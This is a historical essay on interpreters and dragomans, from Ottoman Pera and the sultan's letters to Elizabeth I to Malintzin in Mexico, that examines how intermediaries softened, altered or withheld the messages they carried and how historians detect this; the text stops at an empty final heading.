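# Interpreters and Dragomans Who Shaped the Messages They Carried

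## What interpreters did and how a message can change in their hands

An interpreter puts speech into another language, and a translator does the same with written text. Ambassadors, conquerors, merchants and colonial governors have all depended on such people, usually because they could not communicate otherwise. Many interpreters also negotiated, advised, collected news and decided who got an audience, and some changed the messages they carried. Employers knew this could happen, and over the centuries they tried to prevent it with oaths, language schools, second interpreters and professional codes.

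Even in a village wool sale, an interpreter can change a message without either side knowing. A merchant wants forty bales from a farmer whose language he does not know, and only the innkeeper speaks both languages. The merchant offers nine coins a bale. The innkeeper tells the farmer eight, the farmer agrees, and the innkeeper hands over the money, keeping forty coins for himself. Both men go home content, and neither has any way to find out what the innkeeper did.

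A principal is the person or state an interpreter speaks for, so the merchant and the farmer are the innkeeper's principals. The change from nine to eight is an alteration, which is any difference in meaning, deliberate or not, between what one side said and what the other received. The two men lack a second channel, another way to get the same message and compare it with the innkeeper's version. A written price would do, or a nephew who knew the numbers in both languages. The innkeeper might also have been less likely to change the price if he had known about the nephew.

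ISO's *Translation, interpreting and related technology* (2023), the international standard vocabulary for the field, separates translators from interpreters, but older records seldom do. Rizzi (2021), in *Interpreting in Early Modern Diplomacy*, notes that European documents of the period rarely distinguish the secretary who translated letters from the person who interpreted at an audience, and that many accounts mention only "certain people" who interpreted. The word dragoman covers both jobs. Dragomans interpreted between Ottoman officials and foreigners, and often also negotiated, advised and gathered news. In *Bernard Lewis discusses the history of interpreters*, Lewis, a historian of the Middle East, told the radio host Robert Siegel that dragomans were needed because for centuries the Ottomans disdained to learn European languages and few Europeans could manage Turkish.

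Some messages were relayed through a third language, and therefore through two or more people. London in the sixteenth century had no civil servants who knew Turkish, so a letter in English was translated first into Italian and then from Italian into Turkish, according to an essay by Lewis quoted in UK Commentators' *Mistranslations* (2008). Three centuries earlier, the Flemish friar William of Rubruck carried a letter from Louis IX of France to the Mongol prince Sartach. In *William of Rubruck's Account of the Mongols*, Rubruck writes that he had the letter translated into Arabic and Syriac at Acre, and that scribes at Sartach's camp then put it into Mongol. Sartach replied that the king had written good words but that they contained "certain difficulties". Rubruck could not tell whether the difficulties were in the king's letter or had been introduced in translation.

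### Ways a message changes

Linguists who study interpreting usually start with changes to the words. Bozok and Kıncal (2022), in *Strategies and Errors in Simultaneous Interpreting*, credit Barik with one of the first classifications, which in 1971 sorted departures from the original into omissions, additions, and substitutions or errors. Historians of diplomacy need a longer list, because rank, timing and access matter as much as vocabulary in diplomacy. In an invented example, an envoy gives an interpreter this message: "The King asks the Prince to return the twelve prisoners by the first of May, or he will close the port to the Prince's ships."

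| Alteration | What the Prince hears |
|---|---|
| Omission | The King asks the Prince to return the twelve prisoners by the first of May. |
| Addition | The King asks the Prince to return the twelve prisoners by the first of May, and will pay for their keep, or he will close the port to the Prince's ships. |
| Softening | The King would be glad to see the prisoners home by summer, and hopes that nothing will disturb trade. |
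| Sharpening | The King orders the Prince to hand over the twelve prisoners by the first of May, or he will burn the Prince's ships. |
| Changed title or rank | The King asks the Governor to return the twelve prisoners by the first of May, or he will close the port to the Governor's ships. |
| Substituted concept | The King asks the Prince to return the twelve slaves by the first of May, or he will close the port to the Prince's ships. |
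| Delay | The original sentence, word for word, on the third of May. |
| Gatekeeping | Nothing. The interpreter tells the envoy that the Prince is ill and sees nobody. |

Softening makes a message more polite, deferential or vague than the original. It can count as an alteration even when every fact stays the same, because the ISO definition requires an interpreter to convey a statement's register, chiefly its degree of formality, as well as its meaning. Lewis's standard example comes from the sultan's letters to Elizabeth I. In the Turkish, the sultan wrote as an overlord to a tributary, hoping that she would remain "firm-footed on the path of loyalty and allegiance" to his throne. In the translation, he hoped for continued "sincere friendship".

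Translating a single word in a title can change a message. MEMOrients' *Princely Authority and Sovereignty on Paper* (2022) compares the Turkish and Latin versions of the first letter from Sultan Murad III to Elizabeth. In the Turkish, she is queen of the *wilāyet* of England. A *wilāyet* was a governorship of any size, and Murad's own title listed thirteen of them. The Latin uses *regni*, "kingdom", which removes the difference in rank.

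An interpreter's addition can be almost impossible to notice for someone who doesn't understand the language. *Neutrality in Translation and Interpretation* gives a Deaf patient's account of an appointment at which the doctor was recommending surgery. The interpreter, on her or his own initiative, told the patient in sign language not to book it until the two of them had talked outside. The doctor did not sign and thought the patient just wanted time to think.

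Delay and gatekeeping (deciding which messages or people get through) do not change a message's wording, so comparing texts will not reveal them. MEMOrients' *Letters and Networks* reports that Edward Barton, the second English ambassador to the Ottoman Empire, kept back the original of a letter from the sultan and sent a translation instead. As a result, no one in London could check the translation against the original.

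### Four causes

When a change suited somebody, it is easy to forget that the interpreter may have made it through lack of skill. Roland (1999), in *Interpreters as Diplomats*, describes a freelance interpreter hired by the State Department for President Carter's 1977 visit to Poland. The interpreter had Carter say that he had "abandoned" the United States, when he had merely left it, and turned the Poles' desires for the future into "lusts". These changes count as sharpening, but no one suspects a motive. Competent interpreters make mistakes too. Bozok and Kıncal note that an interpreter struggling to produce the next sentence may reorder information, or drop or modify parts of it.

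Other changes arise because the second language has no equivalent for the concept. The invented King's "prisoners" become "slaves" if the Prince's language has a single word for both, and the Prince may then reply by naming a price. Differences in convention can also change a message. Roland repeats a story in which Emperor Hirohito answered President Nixon with "I'll think about it", a polite Japanese refusal, and the interpreter translated the words without explaining that they meant no. The story looks doubtful, since Japan's post-war emperor had no power to negotiate, but it illustrates how an interpreter can translate the words faithfully and still lose the message.

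Interpreters also altered messages out of self-interest or fear. The innkeeper's forty coins are a clear example of self-interest. For the dangers interpreters faced, Rizzi cites Plutarch's story of a Greek interpreter who died for voicing Persian demands in Greek, and the case of Abd el-Dodar, who came to the court of Elizabeth I with a Moroccan party in 1600. His own companions seem to have poisoned him because he had praised English customs in public. An interpreter facing such risks had good reason to soften a threat or leave out a compliment to the wrong side.

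The remaining cause is an instruction from a patron, who may be one of the principals or someone behind them. Such instructions are hard to document because a patron can give them by word of mouth, or by letting a translator see what displeases him. Lewis compared translations of the same Arabic broadcasts made for the British and American governments. Translators working for Britain usually toned down or dropped anything anti-British and kept everything anti-American, while those working for the United States did the reverse. Lewis thought that such translators slanted their work to avoid offending their employers, but someone in each office could just as well have told them what to leave out.

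One of Roland's anecdotes fits none of the four very well. A new American ambassador in Belgrade cheerfully invited Marshal Tito, the Yugoslav leader, to visit the United States, at a time when any such invitation would have embarrassed Washington. His horrified interpreter turned it into a hope that Tito might come some day, once he had given up power. The interpreter knew both languages, gained nothing obvious and had no orders. He was protecting his principal from himself, on his own judgment. (It is not clear that the new version was the more tactful one to offer a dictator.)

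### Why the words alone rarely show the cause

If only the King's original message and the softened version survive, a historian cannot tell from the wording why it changed, because any of four causes could have produced the same sentence. The interpreter may not have known the verb for closing a port. The Prince's court may have had no accepted way to threaten a prince to his face. The interpreter may have feared a beating, or the King's own chamberlain may have told him to soften the message.

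The letters to Elizabeth show how comparing documents can help trace a change to a translator. The Latin address in the correspondence of 1579 is much more ornate than the one in the treaty letter of September 1580, but the Turkish original of the earlier address is lost. According to MEMOrients, the Turkish letters surviving from 1580 to 1601 almost never vary their form of address, and a chancery collection of 1575 prescribes much the same formula for the kings of France and Poland. The lost original therefore probably used it too, and the court translator, Mustafa, probably added the extra ornament. He was seeking favours from the queen, which gave him a motive, but he may also have been ordered to flatter a useful new trading partner, or simply been proud of his Latin.

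Changes that lean the same way across many documents are better evidence of deliberate alteration than one striking passage. An unskilled translator should insult the reader as often as flatter him, so when every change flatters, lack of skill becomes a poor explanation. Lewis relied on such a pattern when he called the Ottoman mistranslations "systematic" and "purposive". He thought it inconceivable that an Ottoman would address Elizabeth as a fellow sovereign. Yet MEMOrients describes the Latin versions as issuing from the Ottoman court together with the Turkish, so someone above the translator could have known of the milder wording and accepted it. To determine whether the translator acted alone or the chancery allowed the changes, a historian needs evidence from outside the letters, such as a payment, a petition or a written order.

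### How historians detect alteration

The best evidence is a message that survives in both languages, because a historian can then check the whole translation against the source, which the ISO vocabulary calls revision. Lewis found that Elizabeth's letters to the sultan survive in English and Italian, but the Turkish that the sultan heard is lost, so nobody can say what the last translator did. The sultan's letters do survive in successive versions, but these must be used with care. The *wilāyet* in Murad's first letter comes from a chancery copy in Istanbul, and the Latin comes from copies that Spanish and French ambassadors obtained by espionage. Comparing two translations of one original can also reveal changes, as it does with Lewis's broadcasts and, for the Ottoman dragomans, with two Venetian translations of 1594.

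This method works far better for letters than for conversation. Before sound recording, nobody preserved exactly what both parties said at an audience, so historians must rely on separate accounts of the same meeting. These help only if the writers learned what was said from different sources. If two members of an embassy listened to the same interpreter and wrote identical diaries, the diaries count as one source. Similarly, the stolen Latin copies of Murad's letters both descend from a single translation, so their agreement can confirm the Latin wording but can't show whether the translation was faithful.

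Rubruck is the source for the text of a letter from the Great Khan Möngke to Louis IX. In the passage reproduced in Facts and Details' *Mongke Khan's Letter to the King of France*, he admits that he wrote the letter down as well as he could understand it through an interpreter. His text may therefore differ from what Möngke's letter said, and later copies of it would repeat any such errors.

Occasionally an original turns up, and modern scholars can translate it afresh. Pelliot (1923), in *Les Mongols et la papauté*, reported that recent searches in the Vatican archives had uncovered the Persian original of the Great Khan Güyük's reply to Pope Innocent IV, written in 1246 to demand the pope's submission. Historians could now judge how blunt Güyük had been without relying on a medieval intermediary. *The Linguistic Aspects of the Diplomatic Relations*, a study of the letters between Mongol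 khans and European rulers, concludes that their various translators substantially revised the contents.

### Accusations against interpreters

Much of what survives about unfaithful interpreters comes from their employers, and interpreting that went well is mostly missing from the record. An envoy who returned without a treaty had to explain why, and it was convenient to blame the interpreter, who was often of low rank, sometimes foreign, and seldom able to publish a reply. Rizzi finds that it was not unusual for rulers to treat low-ranked interpreters as scapegoats. He also finds little evidence of how employers judged the work of marginal interpreters, such as converts and exiles, except where the interpreter was pleading for something or defending himself.

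Rubruck's complaint about his interpreter is one of the better supported, because the interpreter admitted the problem and Rubruck could partly check the translation himself. The interpreter told him outright that he could not preach because he did not have the proper words. After Rubruck had picked up some of the language, he noticed that when he said one thing the man said "a totally different one", whatever came into his head, and he gave up preaching through him. But Rubruck had learned only some of the language, he was explaining to the king whose letter he carried why he had done so little preaching, and the interpreter left no account of his own.

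Rubruck also suspected his interpreter of self-interest. When officials at Sartach's camp were taking his books and vestments, he feared that the interpreter would misreport his protests. The English translations differ on his reason. In Rockhill's (1900), the man "used to be eager for us to make presents to everyone", while in Peter Jackson's (1990), he wanted the friars to give everything away. Neither version has Rubruck catching him in a false statement on that occasion, so the passage records only a suspicion.

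Admiring stories need the same caution. Roland repeats one from another writer's book about the conference interpreter André Kaminker, who late one evening at the United Nations reduced a long speech by the Soviet minister Molotov to "Mr. Molotov says no". Interpreters had good reason to keep telling such a good story. Without the text of the speech and a record of what Kaminker said in French, nobody can tell how much he left out.

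## Ottoman dragomans who depended on two courts

Many of the dragomans who spoke to the sultan's ministers for European embassies in Istanbul were themselves the sultan's subjects. An embassy paid them and obtained some exemptions from Ottoman law for them, but they lived in the city with their families, and an angry vizier could have them killed. A dragoman who toned down an ambassador's protest might be protecting himself, the ambassador or both. Ambassadors seldom knew Turkish, so they had trouble telling whom the dragoman was protecting.

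### The families of Pera

Venice kept a permanent representative in Istanbul, the bailo, who typically served for two years and knew no Turkish. According to Rothman's *Interpreting Dragomans*, some of the bailo's interpreters belonged to the Venetian citizen families that supplied the republic's secretaries, and others to the nobility of Venice's shrinking colonies. By the seventeenth century most came from Pera, a suburb of Istanbul whose Roman Catholic families traced their roots to Genoese and Venetian settlers.

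These families treated the job almost as property. When the apprentice Ippolito Parada died of plague in 1637, a few months after starting, his family asked Venice to take his fifteen-year-old brother instead, and the bailo supported the request as a work of charity. The post brought a steady income, legal immunities and standing among the Catholics of Pera. Between 1580 and 1670, Venetian dragomans or their close relatives held the offices of prior and sub-prior in that community for a total of 88 years.

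Members of the Navon, Piron and Parada families worked for Venice while their relatives worked for the French, British, Dutch and Habsburg embassies. Venice officially disapproved because it feared espionage, but a dragoman with a cousin at the French embassy was also a good source of French news. In 1641 two baili advised against dismissing even poor dragomans, because the French and English would hire them at once.

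Under this policy, Giovanni Piron was still on the payroll as an apprentice in 1664, at the age of seventy-five. According to the Venetian secretary Ballarino, Piron had visited the bailo's house only at Easter and Christmas for six years. Ballarino was glad that these absences kept Piron uninformed, because Piron's brother interpreted for the English and Piron himself had a grievance about promotion.

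Venetians who came to train as dragomans could also form local ties. Paolo Vecchia, a Venetian citizen, married the daughter of the embassy's senior dragoman, Giovanni Antonio Grillo, in 1644. He assured his government that he had married only to stay in the country and serve Venice until his last breath. Between 1627 and 1629, Venice lost three of its Venetian-born apprentices, two of them because they converted to Islam.

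### Fearful and fearless dragomans

Antonio Tiepolo, reporting to the Senate in 1576 on his time as bailo, complained that a bailo "can never do anything by himself". He wrote that his dragoman often failed to grasp the business in hand or how forcefully the bailo wanted to put it. The dragoman therefore weakened the arguments and showed a timidity that was not the bailo's, and the pasha might then refuse something he would otherwise have granted easily. Matters were worse in the divan, the Ottoman council, which the bailo did not usually attend. The dragoman negotiated there alone, and as an Ottoman subject he was "fearful by his nature".

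Like other envoys, Tiepolo had an interest in blaming his interpreter. He blamed the failings partly on fear, but much of his complaint concerns the interpreter's understanding and skill. He thought a dragoman did better when the bailo helped him with what to say.

Lewis, in *From Babel to Dragoman*, puts more weight on fear. He writes that when a British, French or Austrian ambassador sent a severe message, the dragoman turned it into "a humble supplication". As an example of how dragomans addressed powerful Ottomans, he quotes a petition from George Aida, dragoman of the British consulate in Aleppo, to the commander of the janissaries. Aida describes himself rubbing his "slavish brow" in the dust beneath the commander's feet. But Aida was writing on his own behalf, asking for help from prison. The petition shows how deferential a dragoman could be, but it is weak evidence of how he translated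 an ambassador's words. Rothman also objects that Lewis takes accusations of disloyalty at face value, when the accusers often had their own motives.

In a story from 1573, by contrast, a provincial governor asked the Venetian dragoman Mateca Salvago whether he had brought a gift. Salvago said he had brought silk and other fine cloth, as usual. "But where are my one thousand sequins?" the governor asked. (A sequin was a gold coin worth about a ducat.) Salvago replied that gifts of money were not customary. The governor said cloth was not customary either and demanded to see the bailo. Salvago told him that this was unnecessary, since the bailo could not give him money either, and that he "could not say what was not true".

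The bailo, Andrea Badoer, reported this conversation but was evidently not present. He probably heard it from Salvago, who had every reason to make himself sound firm. Even so, it is believable that Salvago appealed to custom, which a dragoman born in the city knew better than any bailo, to refuse the governor without openly defying him. Another member of the family, Gianesin Salvago, was on very good terms with the grand vizier Rüstem Pasha. According to a bailo's report of 1553, Gianesin laughed with Rüstem and dropped the respectful forms of address.

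Other dragomans had good reason to be afraid. The Ottomans executed Marcantonio Borisi while he was in Venetian service, and Venice paid stipends to his daughters in recognition of his merits. In 1641 Borisi's son-in-law, himself a dragoman, mentioned the execution when he asked Venice to take on his own son as an apprentice. Ottoman authorities had also executed Grillo, Vecchia's father-in-law, by 1649. *The Dragoman Renaissance* (Rothman, 2021) includes pictures of Borisi hanged and Grillo strangled. The pictures listed beside them show their Venetian superiors treated less harshly, with a bailo interrogated and a secretary imprisoned. Dragomans also negotiated and gathered secrets, so the two men were not necessarily executed for something they had interpreted.

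### Two translations of one letter

Two dragomans' translations of one letter survive together with the Ottoman original. In 1594 Sultan Murad III wrote to the doge of Venice, Pasquale Cicogna, about North African corsairs who had raided a Venetian galley in Ottoman waters in the Adriatic. Girolamo Alberti translated the letter in Istanbul, and the bailo sent his version to Venice in early June. About a month later Giacomo de Nores translated it again in Venice, apparently without knowing of Alberti's version. Rothman compared both translations with the original.

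Alberti came from a family of Venetian state secretaries and had attended the school that prepared boys for the chancery. By 1594 he had spent twelve years in the bailo's house, where he translated Ottoman documents almost every day. De Nores was born to a noble family in Cyprus. The Ottomans captured him as a small child when they conquered the island, and he grew up as a slave in the household of an Ottoman bombardier across the water from Istanbul. In 1587 a merchant ransomed him for 260 ducats on his mother's behalf. De Nores reached Venice at seventeen or eighteen with little or no Italian, and two years later he was interpreting there for Ottoman merchants.

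| Passage | Ottoman original | Alberti | De Nores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sultan's court | Threshold of felicity | The sublime Porte | The felicitous Porte |
| The privileges the sultan had granted to Venice | Imperial letter of oath | Sworn imperial articles | A covenant of peace and agreement between the two parties |
| The corsairs' ships | Muslim galleys | Turkish galleys | Muslim galleys |
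| The Venetian official whom the corsairs attacked | *Beğ*, an Ottoman title | *Bei* | *Rettore*, a Venetian title |
| Sinan Pasha, the Ottoman admiral | Vizier, with authority over Algiers | Councillor | Vizier and custodian of Algiers |
| The date | Islamic calendar | Islamic calendar | Islamic calendar, with 4 May added |

Each man was more faithful than the other in places. In the passage on the ships, de Nores stayed close to the original with "Muslim," which leaves open the possibility that the corsairs were not Turks and that the Porte, the Ottoman central government, had only limited control over them. Alberti's "Turkish" loses the distinction, although Venetians of the time often used the word for any Muslim. Alberti was more faithful on the privileges. The sultan had granted them by his own oath, but de Nores turned them into a bargain between two parties, an idea foreign to Ottoman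 diplomacy at the time.

The two translators also handled the sultan's voice differently. De Nores included phrases that mark the story of the raid as reported to the sultan, such as "through a petition just presented to my elevated seat", while Alberti left them out. Towards the end of the letter, Murad urges the doge to bring future complaints to the Ottoman court and not to take matters into his own hands. Alberti kept writing as the sultan here, with a good peace "between us" and a request not to help "our enemies". De Nores stopped speaking as the sultan when the sultan began telling Venetian patricians what to do, and wrote instead of peace "between the two parties" and of "their enemies".

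Rothman links these habits to the two men's careers. Alberti had learned the chancery's conventions, which called for a translator to stay out of sight, and nobody doubted his loyalty to Venice. De Nores had grown up among the Ottomans and had no established Venetian family, so he had reason to show that the sultan's words were not his own. A few months later he petitioned for promotion, reminding the government of the blood his ancestors had shed for Cyprus and describing Turkish manners as "very different from ours".

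She writes that historians know too little about how dragomans translated for the comparison to be conclusive, and she leaves open whether de Nores departed from convention by accident or design. With only one letter, it is hard to separate the effects of his anxiety from those of his late start in Italian or of never having been taught the standard phrases. The letter also cannot show whether fear of the Ottomans made dragomans soften messages, because neither man was a native of Pera and both were translating an Ottoman text for Venice, whereas Tiepolo had complained about how dragomans conveyed Venetian words to a pasha.

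### The sultan's letters to Elizabeth

The change of rank is clearer in Murad's first letter to Elizabeth I, where England is a *wilāyet*, or governorship, in Turkish and a kingdom in Latin. MEMOrients notes that the letter also took the form of a command, which the sultan normally issued to his own subjects. A note at its head called for a satin bag and a silver capsule, the wrapping used for minor rulers such as the princes of the Caucasus. A translator could not hide the low rank this wrapping implied, though it is doubtful that anyone in London understood it. Later letters to Elizabeth travelled in brocade and gold.

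The usual Turkish address to Elizabeth ended with the wish "may her end be good". This blessing, which Ottoman scribes used for non-Muslims, expressed a hope that the person would die a Muslim. The Latin address of September 1580, as MEMOrients prints it, contains no such wish.

The forms of address only partly support Lewis's claim, quoted by UK Commentators, of "systematic mistranslation right through" the sultan's letters. The changes did raise the queen's status, but the amount of flattery was inconsistent. The Latin address varied while the Turkish hardly did, which suggests a translator improvising more than a chancery applying a rule.

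Lewis also told Siegel that translations from English into Turkish "no doubt followed the same pattern". This is a guess, since the Turkish versions are lost. It may also overstate how much a translator needed to do, because Elizabeth was already addressing Murad as more than a fellow monarch. Her reply to one of his letters began "Most renowned Caesar! Most invincible Imperial Majesty".

Englishmen in Istanbul could also learn where they stood without depending on the Latin. Butler (2022), in *Between Company and State*, argues that the first English ambassadors did their daily work there without much concern about clashes of cultural understanding. One of them, Edward Barton, tried to save his surgeon from execution by prostrating himself in a small rowing boat below the palace walls, with a petition to the sultan held to his forehead. Barton clearly understood the Ottoman view of rank,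 though the queen's ministers in London, who had only the letters, may have understood it less.

Mistakes about status could also arise without mistranslation. Butler finds that Ottoman officials mistook William Harborne, the merchant who opened English relations with the Ottomans, for an official envoy. His partners had sent him to obtain a trade deal for themselves, but the sultan's government extended it to all English merchants.

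### Greek dragomans in the sultan's service

The Porte's own earliest known dragomans seem to have been mostly converts to Islam from places such as Hungary, Poland and Italy, according to Lewis. In 1661 the grand vizier appointed a Greek physician, Panagiotis Nikousios, as Grand Dragoman, the senior interpreter of the Ottoman government. Greek families from the Phanar quarter of Istanbul, known as Phanariots, then held the office until the Greek War of Independence began in 1821. They sent their sons to Italian universities, and a successful Grand Dragoman could hope to end his career as prince of Moldavia or Wallachia.

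Miović (2023), in *Alexander Mavrocordatos Exaporite, Grand Dragoman and Secret Adviser to the Porte*, describes how the grand dragoman linked the grand vizier with foreign diplomats and might also travel abroad as an envoy. European governments courted the Porte's dragomans with gifts and regular salaries. The sultan and his viziers generally knew about this and used the dragomans to pass information and disinformation to the courts that paid them, so a foreign ambassador who bought a secret could not be sure whether the vizier had wanted him to have it.

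Nikousios had worked for the Habsburg embassy before he became Grand Dragoman. For decades he remained friends with Venetian dragomans and the baili who employed them, and Rothman notes that he gave them news from the grand vizier's chambers. In 1807, under British pressure, the Porte beheaded a later Grand Dragoman, Alexandros Soutzos, for allegedly leaking confidential agreements to the French.

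Alexander Mavrocordatos succeeded Nikousios in 1673, and the office remained associated with him until he died in 1709, a period in which there were twenty grand viziers. He had studied medicine at Padua and Bologna and written a thesis defending the circulation of the blood. After the failed siege of Vienna in 1683, a new grand vizier imprisoned him with his wife and mother, and he bought their release with a large payment to the sultan. In 1688 he and another envoy went to Vienna to explore peace with the Habsburg emperor. A change of vizier then turned Ottoman policy back towards war, and the two men were afraid to go home. The emperor protected them by withholding permission to leave until that vizier was dead. The French king, meanwhile, granted Mavrocordatos an annual reward more than once and suspended it when he delivered less than expected.

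Mavrocordatos's most famous negotiation was at Karlowitz, where the Ottomans made peace with the Habsburgs and their allies in 1699. Petrović and Mijatović (2025) note that the treaty was the first peace the Ottomans negotiated as the defeated side. Their chief delegate, Rami Mehmed, set the strategy but spoke no European language. Rubicon's *The 1699 Treaty of Karlowitz* therefore describes Mavrocordatos as the main Ottoman interlocutor.

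In a well-known story, Mavrocordatos brought the two sides together by telling each that the other wanted peace. It is unclear who first told the story, and it could easily have arisen after the event because he was such a celebrated negotiator. The trick would have taken place during the preliminary talks. Gounaris, in *The Turks Are Like Women; quidquid volunt, valde volunt*, examines those that Mavrocordatos held with the English ambassador, William Paget, in December 1697 and January 1698. He observes that nobody had thoroughly analysed them before, although they eventually led to the treaty. To confirm the story, a historian would need to find out what Mavrocordatos told each side before either had made an offer.

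Even if Mavrocordatos did tell each side that the other wanted peace, this may have been true. The Ottomans were losing the war, and Miović explains that Emperor Leopold I valued peace mainly because French expansion threatened him. In that case, Mavrocordatos concealed at most which side had asked first. The grand vizier also had other sources of news. Poulios (2022) describes a French nobleman who came to the vizier's tent in the early spring of 1698, when preliminary negotiations were well under way, and offered the French king's mediation.

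After the treaty both courts rewarded Mavrocordatos. The sultan clothed him in sable, and Leopold gave him 50,000 piastres and a collection of Byzantine chronicles. Foreign gifts to the Porte's dragomans were routine, so the money was not necessarily payment for favours in the negotiations. According to Miović, historians agree that his dealings with foreign powers did not call his loyalty to the Ottomans into question.

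### Whether softening helped the ambassador

Berridge (2003), in *English Dragomans and Oriental Secretaries*, writes that the more experienced ambassadors valued having dragomans soften their words, because some envoys were self-important and short-tempered. Robert Liston, British ambassador in Istanbul for the second time from 1812, wrote in an 1814 letter that he wanted at least some English-born dragomans but opposed replacing all the local ones. An Englishman, he thought, might feel bound to "uphold the firmness of our national character" at the wrong moment, when a local dragoman's "pliability and mild deportment" could win an important point.

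Pliability could do little when the two sides disagreed about something definite, as an audience in 1677 shows. When the new grand vizier, Kara Mustafa, received the French ambassador, the Marquis de Nointel, the ambassador's stool was on the floor. Earlier viziers had allowed it on the raised platform, and Nointel carried it up there himself and sat on it. The vizier ordered Nointel's dragoman to tell the ambassador to move, but Nointel told the dragoman to be quiet. Kara Mustafa then sent in Mavrocordatos, a close friend of Nointel's.

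Mavrocordatos first begged Nointel to control his temper and give way gracefully. When this failed, he said bluntly in Italian that the grand vizier commanded the chair to be placed below. Nointel replied that the grand vizier could command his chair but could not command him. An Ottoman official burst in, someone pulled the stool from under the ambassador, and he stormed out. Neither the soft wording nor the blunt one had moved him, because Kara Mustafa wanted the stool on the floor and no wording could change that. Nointel later accepted the vizier's terms and paid for his reconciliation with an extra present worth 3,000 dollars.

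The English ambassador, Sir John Finch, faced the same demand and drafted a protest telling the vizier that he had long-serving servants who knew the old custom. His dragomans agreed that the claim was true but refused to deliver the protest, since the vizier would know at once who had told Finch. Finch complained to London about their "timidity and cowardesse", then rewrote the passage in vaguer terms. This weakened the protest, but Finch had made the change himself and knew what the vizier would read.

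The Levant Company, the English trading body that financed the embassy for most of its history, was less tolerant than Liston of dragomans who softened messages. In 1814 it complained of the dragomans' "continual defeats" in seeking redress for merchants. Five years later it wrote to the foreign secretary that a dragoman might not choose, or might not dare, to deliver a message "with all its original energy". Fearful dragomans were only one possible explanation for the company's failures. The same letter blamed Liston for being too mild. Also, since 1804 the government had paid the ambassador and left commercial business to a consul-general, who had much less authority at the Porte.

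These dragomans worked for both the company and the ambassador, and the two wanted different things. The company paid the salaries and wanted firmness, while Liston, who directed the political work, saw a use for tact. A softened protest could therefore suit Liston but not the company. Liston's argument also works best when the ambassador knows what his dragoman is doing, as Finch did. If a dragoman softened a threat without telling him, the ambassador would take the vizier's refusal as defiance, when the vizier had only turned down a polite request.

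## Indigenous interpreters in the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

The best-known indigenous interpreters in the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru were captured by the Spanish or given to them, and learned the language from the men who held them, whereas the dragomans of Pera competed for their posts and passed them on to relatives.

### How captives became interpreters

Malintzin, who interpreted for Hernán Cortés in Mexico, came from the Gulf coast and probably grew up speaking Nahuatl, the language of the Aztec capital. She was sold or kidnapped into slavery between the ages of eight and twelve and ended up among Maya speakers at Potonchán. After Cortés defeated the town in 1519, its leaders gave him twenty enslaved women, including her. The Spaniards baptised her Marina and gave her to one of Cortés's captains. Nahuatl speakers called her Malintzin, which Spaniards heard as Malinche.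 An early Spanish account in American Heritage compares the ending *-tzin*, a mark of courtesy, to the Spanish *don*.

Cortés discovered that Malintzin knew Nahuatl when envoys from the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, came to the coast. The historian Francisco López de Gómara, who published in 1552 and never went to Mexico, wrote that Cortés promised her "more than liberty" if she helped him reach Moctezuma. She could have hidden her Nahuatl, but then she would have remained the slave of the captain to whom Cortés had given her.

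According to *El intérprete Felipillo entre incas y conquistadores* (Plötz, 2016), the Spaniards recruited interpreters systematically in Peru. On early voyages down the Pacific coast they took boys, who could then learn Spanish before the conquest began. Pedro Cieza de León, a soldier who wrote around 1550, says that local people gave the Spaniards two boys, whom the Spaniards named Felipe and Martín. The Andean writer Felipe Guaman Poma de Ayala, writing around 1615, says that the Spaniards stole Felipe. The two are better known by the diminutives Felipillo and Martinillo.

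Felipillo came from a family of fishermen or artisans, while Martinillo was the nephew of a local lord and grew up around speakers of Quechua, the Inca language. Francisco Pizarro, who led the conquest, took Felipillo to Spain in 1529 and brought him back for the invasion. By then the boy depended on the Spaniards for food, protection and passage home.

### From Spanish through Maya to Nahuatl

At first Malintzin could not speak to Cortés directly. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard shipwrecked in 1511, had lived as a captive among the Maya of Yucatán until Cortés recovered him in 1519. He knew Yucatec Maya but no Nahuatl, so a message to Moctezuma's envoys took three steps:

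1. Cortés spoke to Aguilar in Spanish.
2. Aguilar repeated the message to Malintzin in Maya.
3. Malintzin gave it to the envoys in Nahuatl.

Malintzin translated replies from Nahuatl into Maya, and Aguilar translated the Maya into Spanish. Meaning could be lost between the two interpreters because Malintzin had learned Chontal Maya, which differs enough from Aguilar's Yucatec to hamper understanding, though she may also have picked up Yucatec from traders. Courtesy was also hard to translate, since Nahua nobles used a register called *tecpillahtolli*, or lordly speech, which relied on indirection and reverential endings. If a lord called himself Cortés's humble servant, Malintzin had to convey in Maya that he was being polite. Aguilar, who had not understood the Nahuatl, then had to decide how serious to make the statement sound in Spanish.

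Neither Malintzin nor Jerónimo de Aguilar knew the language of the Totonacs, who lived near the coast, so Malintzin had to ask for someone who spoke Nahuatl. The historian Frances Karttunen calls it a wonder that "any communication was accomplished at all" through this longer chain. Yet Cortés first learned from the Totonacs that Moctezuma had opponents.

Aguilar became unnecessary as Malintzin learned Spanish, but the sources do not give a date. In Cortés's account, she was still reporting through Aguilar at Cholula in October 1519. Gómara mentions both interpreters at the meeting with Moctezuma on 8 November, while other accounts have her interpreting alone. Dropping Aguilar removed one opportunity for error, but Cortés still had no way to check her Nahuatl. Another Spaniard, Juan Pérez de Arteaga, was learning the language, but from Malintzin herself.

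### The warning at Cholula

On their way to the capital, the Spaniards and their allies from the city-state of Tlaxcala massacred people in Cholula, a city allied with Moctezuma. Cortés justified the attack in his second letter to the king, which MacNutt's edition dates to 30 October 1520. He wrote that a Cholulan woman had warned his interpreter Malintzin of an ambush and offered her shelter, and that Malintzin had told Aguilar, who told him. Cortés then privately questioned a Cholulan man, who confirmed the plot, but he would have needed the same interpreters to understand him.

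Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier on the expedition who finished his history in the 1560s, gives a fuller account, in which the woman was a noble who offered Malintzin marriage to her son, and Malintzin played along until she had learned the details. The Florentine Codex, a history that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua collaborators, contains no such warning. In its account, the Tlaxcalans turned the Spaniards against Cholula, Tlaxcala's enemy.

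The historians Camilla Townsend and Ross Hassig suspect that the Spaniards invented Malintzin's discovery to justify the massacre. Hassig points out that Cholula had abandoned Tlaxcala for the Aztecs only a year or two earlier, so the Tlaxcalans had their own reason to want an attack. Cortés told a version of the story within about a year, so Díaz did not add it later, but Cortés also had the greatest need to justify the massacre. Later writers treated the episode as proof that Malintzin betrayed her people. Even if it happened, she passed on a warning, and nothing in the story suggests that she altered it.

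### Moctezuma's speech of welcome

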